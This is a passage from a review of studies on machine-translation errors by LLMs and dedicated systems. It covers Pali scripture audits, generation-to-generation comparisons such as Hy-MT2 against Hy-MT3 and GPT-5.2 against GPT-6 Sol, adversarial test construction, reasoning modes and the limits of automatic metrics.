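The researchers had no separate category for hallucinations, which they consider too vague to apply when a correct translation often needs interpretation. They would count an invented mineral as a wrong term, so their terminology errors may include some output that others would call hallucinated.

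Readers and software would both have trouble detecting these failures. The specialists gave GPT-5's translation of one recipe passage 0 out of 100. COMET scored it 73.3 against a specialist's English version, only a few points below its average for the recipes.

### The Pali audit

In translations from Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures, omissions were the most common serious error. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, had Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 1,700 passages into English. Each passage already had three respected human translations, which the researchers used to decide which of the 6,800 machine translations to examine.

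A program turned every translation into a vector representing its meaning. The centre is the average of the three human vectors, and the measure is

drift = distance of the machine translation from the centre ÷ average distance of the human translations from the centre

A drift of 1 means the machine translation is as far from the centre as a typical human one. Metzger and colleagues sent the 1,203 translations with a drift above 1.5 to three LLM judges, who saw the Pali and the human versions. The judges called 865 valid alternatives and found 169 minor errors and 169 major errors, with "major" meaning that the error would seriously mislead a reader.

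| Major error | Grok 4.3 | The other three models together |
|---|---|---|
| Omission or truncation | 48 | 4 |
| Wrong doctrinal term | 19 | 16 |
| Addition or hallucination | 13 | 7 |
| Reversed negation | 13 | 5 |
| Wrong person acting or acted upon | 10 | 12 |
| Repeated text left abbreviated, as in the Pali | 10 | 1 |
| Other | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 116 | 53 |

Grok accounts for 48 of the 52 omissions. Without Grok, errors in doctrinal terms are the most common type and omissions are rare, as in the Galen translations. The researchers sent many passages in each request, which might have caused some of the truncation, but the other models received passages in the same way and seldom omitted any.

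The three stronger models made different major errors. Ten of Claude's 26 involved doctrinal terms, and six of Gemini's 18 confused who did what to whom. GPT-5.5 made only nine, spread over several categories. These counts are too small to establish a lasting difference between the models. The models seldom failed on the same passage. Of the 150 passages with at least one major error, 132 had one in only one model's translation, although the judges didn't see the other models' translations if their drift was low.

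In one verse, the daughters of Māra, a tempter figure, promise to tie up the Buddha and bring him under their father's control. The machine translation confuses the roles and has them promise to tie up their father. It is readable and keeps nearly every word of the verse, and none of the words involved is rare.

This audit is weaker evidence than the Galen study because LLMs did most of the judging. Metzger and colleagues checked the LLM judges against 300 translations labelled by one of the researchers, who has formal training in Pali. The judges found two-thirds of the errors the researcher had labelled major, and two-thirds of the errors they called major matched the researcher's labels. They found only about half of all errors, including minor ones.

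Selection by drift probably also favours omissions, because dropping half a passage changes its overall meaning a great deal, while one wrong doctrinal term may barely move the vector. Among the 300 checked translations, 1 to 2 per cent of those below the cut-off had major errors. If that rate holds for the roughly 5,600 translations that the judges never saw, they contain another 55 to 110 major errors, and wrong terms could be more common among them.

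### Rare terms, omissions and severity

Rare terms seem to cause terminology errors far more than omissions. Galen's recipes had many more rare words than *On Mixtures*, and the models made 124 more terminology errors in them but only one more omission. In the French abstracts, terminology errors were the most common type for DeepL and Systran and among the most common for eTranslation, while omission was not in any system's top ten. Omissions depended more on which model or person was translating or editing, as with Grok and perhaps the specialists who corrected the abstracts.

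The severity of a wrong term depends on whether the reader can work out the intended meaning. A Croatian officer will understand an unofficial phrase for information security, but someone reading a recipe cannot tell that it names the wrong mineral, and a parent may not know that "test tube" should be "feeding tube". This probably explains why critical errors were concentrated in lists of ingredients, which give the reader little context.

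Serious omissions can occur in sentences without rare words. A program that flags unusual vocabulary would have passed the sentence about rescue medicines, which was in plain English. Comparing text lengths is also unreliable. Among the Pali translations with high drift, length correlated only weakly with major errors (−0.12), perhaps because a translation can lose a clause and still be as long as expected. To find missing content, someone has to match each statement in the source with its counterpart in the translation. Wrong terms have to be checked by someone who knows the subject, as shown by the 131 errors that translators left in the French abstracts.

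## Do newer model generations make fewer errors?

Newer models seem to make fewer translation errors than their predecessors on the same texts, but few studies test this directly, and LLM judges counted most of the errors. In the most detailed comparison, Tencent's Hy-MT3 made about half as many errors as Hy-MT2, and omissions and additions fell the most. However, in one small study GPT-4 scored worse than GPT-3.5 for accuracy. Even the strongest LLMs of 2026 fail on more than half of the texts in a test that volunteers wrote to make them fail.

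### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, successive versions of one model family translate the same texts with the same prompt and settings, and the same people mark the errors by type and severity without knowing which version produced each translation. Ideally, none of the versions was trained on the texts. This is hard to ensure with old tests, because a model from 2026, unlike one from 2023, may have been trained on texts and reference translations that WMT published in 2024.

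Yearly WMT results don't meet these conditions. The texts are new every year, and in 2025 Kocmi and colleagues began selecting them for difficulty. The annotators have changed too, and so has the annotation method, from ESA with one translation on the screen to three side by side. Zouhar and colleagues point out in their paper on the Last Translation Benchmark that scores from separate campaigns have no common scale, so a fair evaluation of a new model requires evaluating the earlier ones again alongside it.

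Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere measured how much the choice of test matters. They had people use ESA to mark errors in one unchanged system's translations, first of WMT's 2024 texts and later of its 2026 texts. The table shows the share of segments with at least one major error, for six of the nine languages and for all nine together.

| Language | 2024 texts | 2026 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican Spanish | 14.2% | 34.9% |
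| German | 22.9% | 37.1% |
| Japanese | 14.6% | 28.9% |
| French | 7.6% | 13.9% |
| Italian | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| Korean | 29.9% | 19.3% |
| Average of nine | 15.8% | 24.0% |

The same system's rate of major errors rose by half between the 2024 texts and the 2026 texts. If a newer model made a third fewer major errors than this one on any text, its rate on the 2026 texts would be 16.0 per cent. Anyone who compared that with the older model's 15.8 per cent on the 2024 texts would see no progress.

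The two campaigns also took place in different months and had partly different annotators and different competing systems, so the texts may not explain the whole rise. Kocmi and colleagues think the marking of major errors remained comparable. How much of the rise the texts explain matters little here, because all these factors also change from one WMT to the next.

### GPT-3.5 against GPT-4

The oldest comparison is dated, but it is one of the few in which professional translators counted the errors of two model generations. In *ChatGPT as a Translation Engine* (Sutanto, Gatti De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025), two translators used MQM to score translations of three documents: a scientific abstract and a passage from a novel, both translated into Japanese, and a news article translated into English. Each model received either a short prompt or a detailed one that specified the field, style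 and tone. The figures are penalty points, so lower is better.

| System | Total | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, short prompt | 84.5 | 55.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4, short prompt | 95.8 | 82.7 | 11.8 |
| GPT-3.5, detailed prompt | 83.2 | 59.7 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4, detailed prompt | 103.3 | 81.0 | 15.5 |

With the short prompt, GPT-4 got 48 per cent more penalty points for accuracy than GPT-3.5 and less than half as many for fluency. A reader who couldn't check the source would probably have preferred GPT-4's translations, although they were less accurate. The test covered only three documents, so one badly translated passage could account for much of the gap, and the scores don't separate major from minor errors.

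For one sentence in the news article, the amount of context mattered at least as much as the model generation. In it, a man tastes a rice ball and praises its sea bream stock. The Japanese word for sea bream, *tai*, is written in a script in which it also spells "Thai". Sutanto and colleagues print 12 translations of the sentence, from the two GPT models and two commercial systems, and 11 of them mention a Thai broth or Thai flavours. The exception came from GPT-4, which wrote "snapper soup" when given the detailed prompt and the whole article. Given the same prompt and only the one sentence, GPT-4 mentioned Thai flavours and added "big thumbs up from me!"

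### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Sol

In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026) had LLMs translate the subtitles of five Soviet comedies and scored only the 71 lines that Russian speakers had voted the most memorable. The study mainly compares GPT-5.2 with GPT-6 Sol. The release in between, GPT-5.4, was tested only in its mini version and on one film.

The researchers tested each model with and without a short explanation of why each line is hard to translate. One author, a native Russian speaker who has worked as a professional translator, marked errors without knowing which prompt had produced each translation. The score is the number of major errors per line, with each minor error counting as a fifth of a major one.

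Over the four films with published confidence intervals, GPT-5.2's translations averaged 0.24 unaided and 0.20 with explanations. Translations that people had approved in advance scored 0.06. GPT-6 Sol gained much more from the explanations and came close to the approved translations on most films when it had them. Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that newer models have become much better at using such explanations but still can't reliably write their own.

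In one of the films, a kindergarten director dressed as the wolf in a children's show introduces himself with a rhyming couplet. Without help, models almost always translated it accurately but lost the rhyme. When told that Russians still quote the line, current models mostly made it rhyme. Another film has a catchphrase in ungrammatical Russian, something like "'Twasn't my fault!" GPT-6 Sol translated it into standard English unless the explanation mentioned how the character talks. The newest GPT model in the study therefore still makes the older one's typical error, flattening, when it isn't given such an explanation.

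The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because GPT-5.2 ran at a temperature of 0.8 and GPT-6 Sol at 1.0, the only setting it allows, with reasoning switched off. The one person who did the English scoring had also approved the explanations. But translations that follow the explanation don't automatically score better. On one film, GPT-5.2 made 0.22 errors per line with the explanation and 0.08 without it.

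Neural metrics would not have shown the improvement. When Zamaraeva and colleagues scored the same lines with CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, the metrics tended to rate the unaided translations among the best and the ones with explanations among the worst, because they favour wording close to the source. A study that relies on these metrics could therefore wrongly report that a new generation is worse because it no longer translates jokes word for word.

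The WMT 2026 terminology task may have had a similar result. The programme on Machine Translate lists its findings with the subtitle "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them".

There is less evidence on Claude. Zamaraeva and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 but no earlier Claude model, and the Last Translation Benchmark includes Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two models of different sizes from the same generation. The two studies used different texts and scoring methods, so comparing their results can't show whether newer Claude versions make fewer errors.

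### Two generations of Tencent's translation model

*Hy-MT3* is the closest thing to a fair test that separates error types, though it comes from Tencent, which developed the models. It compares the 30-billion-parameter versions of Tencent's second- and third-generation translation models on the same 5,000 texts, 500 from each of ten fields such as medicine, law and sport. Two LLMs, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, marked the errors without seeing a human translation. The figure for each error type is the share of texts with at least one such error.

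| | Hy-MT2 | Hy-MT3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per text | 2.14 | 1.13 | −47% |
| Texts scoring below 60 out of 100 | 7.4% | 2.2% | −70% |
| Omission or addition | 21.2% | 5.5% | −74% |
| Mistranslation | 56.0% | 31.8% | −43% |
| Instructions not followed | 16.5% | 9.8% | −40% |
| Wrong terms | 28.3% | 17.9% | −37% |

Every type of error became less common from Hy-MT2 to Hy-MT3, but omissions and additions fell proportionally more than mistranslations. Mistranslations were 2.6 times as common as omissions and additions in Hy-MT2's output, and 5.8 times as common in Hy-MT3's. A customer who switched to Hy-MT3 would still need someone to check meanings and terms, but would find missing or added content much less often.

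Tencent attributes the improvement in following instructions mainly to Hy-MT3 preserving formatting better and no longer continuing the source text with sentences of its own, which Wu and colleagues would call a hallucination. The examples of mistranslation include Hy-MT2 turning a person's name, Xia Yuyu, into "the summer rains" and adding praise that wasn't in the English to an advertisement for a food supplement.

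The table doesn't separate major errors from minor ones. Its closest measure of serious failures is the share of texts scoring below 60, which fell by 70 per cent, so serious failures probably declined faster than errors in general. The newer model scored higher than the older one on 58.9 per cent of texts and lower on 15.5 per cent.

Three things limit this result. Tencent developed both models and the judging method, and has an interest in the outcome. It also presents Hy-MT2's errors on these texts as the reason for the new model's design, so the test concentrates on the problems its engineers set out to fix. Finally, the absolute rates depend heavily on the evaluators and the texts. In a separate evaluation of game texts, people found wrong terms in 0.08 per cent of Hy-MT3's translations, whereas the LLM judges found them in 17.9 per cent of its translations of general texts. The ratio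 between the two models' rates is more reliable than either rate because the same judges assessed both models on the same texts.

Tencent also compared its judging method with ten annotators majoring in English, on 651 pairs of translations between Chinese and English. The method preferred the same translation as the experts in 60 per cent of pairs, compared with an average of 55 per cent for the annotators. The method did slightly better than the annotators, but its agreement with the experts is still low for anyone relying on a single mark.

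Cohere's comparison of its own models also found improvement, but did not separate error types. GPT-5.6 Sol judged their translations of WMT's 2026 texts, giving the company's 2025 translation model 70.0 and its 2026 successor 83.6. The newer model used 90 per cent of required glossary terms, up from 57 per cent for the older one. Cohere sells these models, but the test came out after the newer one was finished, so neither could have been trained on its texts.

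Stray text around the translation has probably become rarer between generations too. In Qian and Scherrer's test, Qwen3 30B added far less of it than Qwen2.5 32B when the prompt only labelled the languages. The gap was much smaller when the prompt asked for only the translation, so much of the progress was in leaving out stray text without being told to.

A newer version does not always score higher, however. In Tencent's tables, Qwen3.8-27B scored lower than the earlier Qwen3.6-35B on FLORES-200 sentences to and from English (85.4 against 89.4) and slightly lower on the WMT26 texts (72.7 against 73.2), but slightly higher on the 5,000 general texts (85.5 against 84.5). Both models ran without reasoning. They differ in size, and a customer replacing one with the other would have to test them on their own texts.

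### When old tests become too easy

Progress is hard to see on a test that the older model already does well on. A second scoring method, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, shows this for Tencent's two generations. The newer model raised the score from 90.9 to 91.4 on FLORES-200 sentences to and from English in the better-supported languages, and from 75.4 to 81.1 on the WMT26 texts.

In human counts by Kocmi and colleagues, an unnamed strong system still had a major error in about one in six segments of the 2024 test. They describe WMT24++, the expanded version of that test, as mostly solved by the top systems. This is close to true for Brazilian Portuguese, where 6.6 per cent of segments had a major error, and French (7.6 per cent), but hardly for Korean (29.9 per cent). Their stronger point is that the remaining errors are too rare for automatic metrics to rank good systems, because a metric's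 bias towards certain wordings then affects its scores more than the errors do.

Researchers have responded by making tests harder. One method is MT-breaker, which Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, describe as an imitation of a person probing a system for weaknesses:

1. The system under test translates an ordinary English text.
2. An LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the text and the translation, and rewrites the text to make it harder.
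3. The system translates the new version, and the cycle repeats ten times.
4. Automatic scoring picks the version with the worst translation.

A pilot's remark about practising "stalls and slow flight", for example, became one about stalls, spins and "unusual attitudes", where "attitude" means the angle of the aircraft. A variant of the method that starts without a real text produces even harder examples, but an LLM rated their naturalness at 30 out of 100, compared with 83 for the rewritten texts and 93 for the originals.

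The experiment included Gemini 2.0 Flash and its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, translating into five languages. Each score is the average of a neural metric and an LLM's rating, and higher is better.

| Texts | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WMT texts | 89.9 | 89.2 |
| Rewritten to defeat Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| Rewritten to defeat Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.4 | 77.4 |
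| Rewritten to defeat four systems at once | 78.3 | 78.0 |

The newer version would appear four points better than the older one on a hard test built from the older version's failures, but six points worse on a test built from its own. The two versions scored almost the same on the ordinary texts and on the texts designed to be hard for four systems together. Any hard test built from particular models' failures, including HalloMTBench, favours models released after it, because their failures weren't used to choose the texts.

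These scores are automatic, so the two Gemini versions could still differ in subtle errors. Zouhar and colleagues did confirm with expert MQM annotators that the rewritten texts were harder to translate.

The Last Translation Benchmark gives a more favourable picture of later Gemini releases. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed every rule on 10.9 per cent of the 911 evaluation texts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite on 18.3 per cent. The selection of texts worked against the newer model, because volunteers saw its output, but not that of 2.5 Flash, while deciding which examples were hard enough. Judging by its name, the newer model also belongs to a cheaper tier. The result is good evidence of progress on idioms, cultural references and ambiguous words, although an LLM judged whether the translations passed the rules.

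The corresponding GPT figures are less informative. GPT-5.4 Mini passed 6.7 per cent of the texts, while GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna passed 17.7 and 21.0 per cent. Part of the gap comes from the selection, because volunteers had seen the output of GPT-5.4 Mini but not that of the other two. The three models may also belong to different price tiers.

Newer models can therefore make fewer errors on old texts and still make many on new ones. A model that judges translations can miss the same problems as the translator if it isn't told what to look for. Given the usual general instruction to rate quality, Gemma 4 scored GPT-5.6 Sol's translations of the benchmark's texts 87 out of 100 and the volunteers' own translations 78. Given the volunteers' rules, it found that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on about two texts in three.

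The rules also partly solve the problem of comparing results over time, because they are fixed and can be used to test future models without new human annotation. Zouhar and colleagues found that rankings based on the rules changed little with the choice of LLM judge, and that judges showed less preference for their own translations. On a scale where 0 means no self-preference and 100 the maximum, Gemma 4 scored 28 as an ordinary judge and 9 with the rules. However, later releases of the benchmark will include examples chosen against newer models, so scores won't be comparable between releases.

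### Reasoning models

Letting LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer has helped greatly in mathematics and programming. *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also reduces translation errors by switching reasoning on and off in four models, which is a cleaner comparison than one between two releases. The models translated WMT24++ texts from English into nine languages, and the translations were scored with the neural metric XCOMET-XL.

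Tencent ran the same kind of comparison with newer models on the WMT26 texts. The table shows Tencent's scores from GPT-OSS-120B, because the company's other judges belong to model families that were also being tested.

| Model | Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | WMT24++, XCOMET-XL | 80.4 | 80.1 |
| Command A Reasoning | WMT24++, XCOMET-XL | 78.3 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | WMT24++, XCOMET-XL | 79.9 | 78.6 |
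| DeepSeek-R1 | WMT24++, XCOMET-XL | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | WMT26, LLM judge | 81.6 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | WMT26, LLM judge | 81.3 | 83.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | WMT26, LLM judge | 77.7 | 80.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | WMT26, LLM judge | 79.2 | 83.5 |

Reasoning lowered the score of every model in the first study and raised the score of every model shown from the second. The studies used different models, texts and scoring methods, so the table can't show which of these is responsible. The small declines may well come from the metric. xCOMET tends to favour literal wording, and a model that reasons before translating may well move further from the source. DeepSeek-R1's drop is too large for the metric alone to explain. It was concentrated in Japanese, Korean and Chinese, where reasoning lowered its score by 6 to 9 points, compared with an average of about 2 in the other six languages.

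The difficulty of the texts probably matters as well. Rajaee and colleagues had Cohere's translation model draft translations of 320,000 documents, revise each draft for accuracy and then for fluency, and produce a final version. Fewer than a tenth improved by a meaningful amount, because the first draft was usually good already. Long deliberation over a good draft has little to fix and may make the translation worse. In Tencent's tables, reasoning raised the score of the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 by 1 point on translations between English and the better-supported languages, and by 5 points on the lower-resource ones.

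Rajaee and colleagues also looked at what the models wrote while reasoning about a translation. The models mostly split the text into pieces and translated them in order, rather than weighing alternatives. As a rough measure, the researchers counted the words "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often signal a change of mind. Command A Reasoning used them about one and a half times per text, DeepSeek-R1 about once in nine texts, and the other two almost never. Giving a weaker model the reasoning of a stronger one helped DeepSeek-R1 but not Command A Reasoning.

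They then trained a model on the 28,000 documents where revision had clearly helped, with the drafts and corrections arranged as reasoning, and translation quality improved significantly. *How Well Do Large Reasoning Models Translate?* (2025) lists four earlier projects that trained models to reason about translation, and describes the approach as promising but young. Cohere's 2026 translation model doesn't reason, and having it mark and then correct the errors in its own draft raised its score only from 83.6 to 84.4.

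Reasoning might also cause over-interpretation, where a translation spells out or exaggerates what the source only implies. These scores can't show this because they don't separate error types, but the subtitle study contains a hint. In the film where explanations made GPT-5.2 worse, a woman scornfully calls a man a "culinarian". With the explanation in its prompt, GPT-5.2 sometimes turned her sarcasm into an open insult, such as "You helpless oaf!" The explanation came from people, not the model's own reasoning, but the example suggests how thinking more about a line's intention can lead a model to overstate it.

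Some evidence suggests, by contrast, that deliberation helps on texts with a hidden difficulty. LLMs did slightly better on the Last Translation Benchmark when they wrote their own rules before translating. Zouhar and colleagues attribute this to what is effectively longer reasoning. Zamaraeva and colleagues let the models search the web for the famous lines and analyse them unaided. This didn't improve GPT-5.2's translations, but for every film the human evaluator preferred the translations Claude Opus 5.5 produced with the search. The two models come from different companies, so the contrast isn't strictly between generations.

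Reasoning is also expensive. Tencent estimates that it typically takes between several times and more than ten times as much computing per text.

### Commercial services at two dates

None of these studies had a commercial service translate the same texts on two different dates. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere tested Google Translate and DeepL once, in 2026. The MT-breaker experiment used Google Translate in August 2025, with different texts and a different scoring method. The closest substitutes are Tencent's and Cohere's comparisons of their own products, and both companies benefit from showing progress.

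Any improvement in a commercial service is likely to come in jumps, because the company replaces the model behind it on particular days, as DeepL has done several times. Measuring an improvement therefore requires tests before and after a replacement, since any difference in scores between two tests of the same model would come from the annotators or from chance.

Researchers usually can't rerun an older model because companies withdraw it, as DeepL did with Classic, so they need translations saved at the time. WMT's organisers collect translations from online services every year, so a team could send the 2025 texts to the same services today and have one group of annotators judge the old and new versions side by side. The organisers would have to cooperate, because WMT hides the services' names, and a service may since have trained on the published texts. A company that pays for translation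 can avoid both problems by using its own confidential documents. It can keep a few hundred of this year's translations, request new translations of the same texts next year, and have the same translators judge both sets without knowing which is which.
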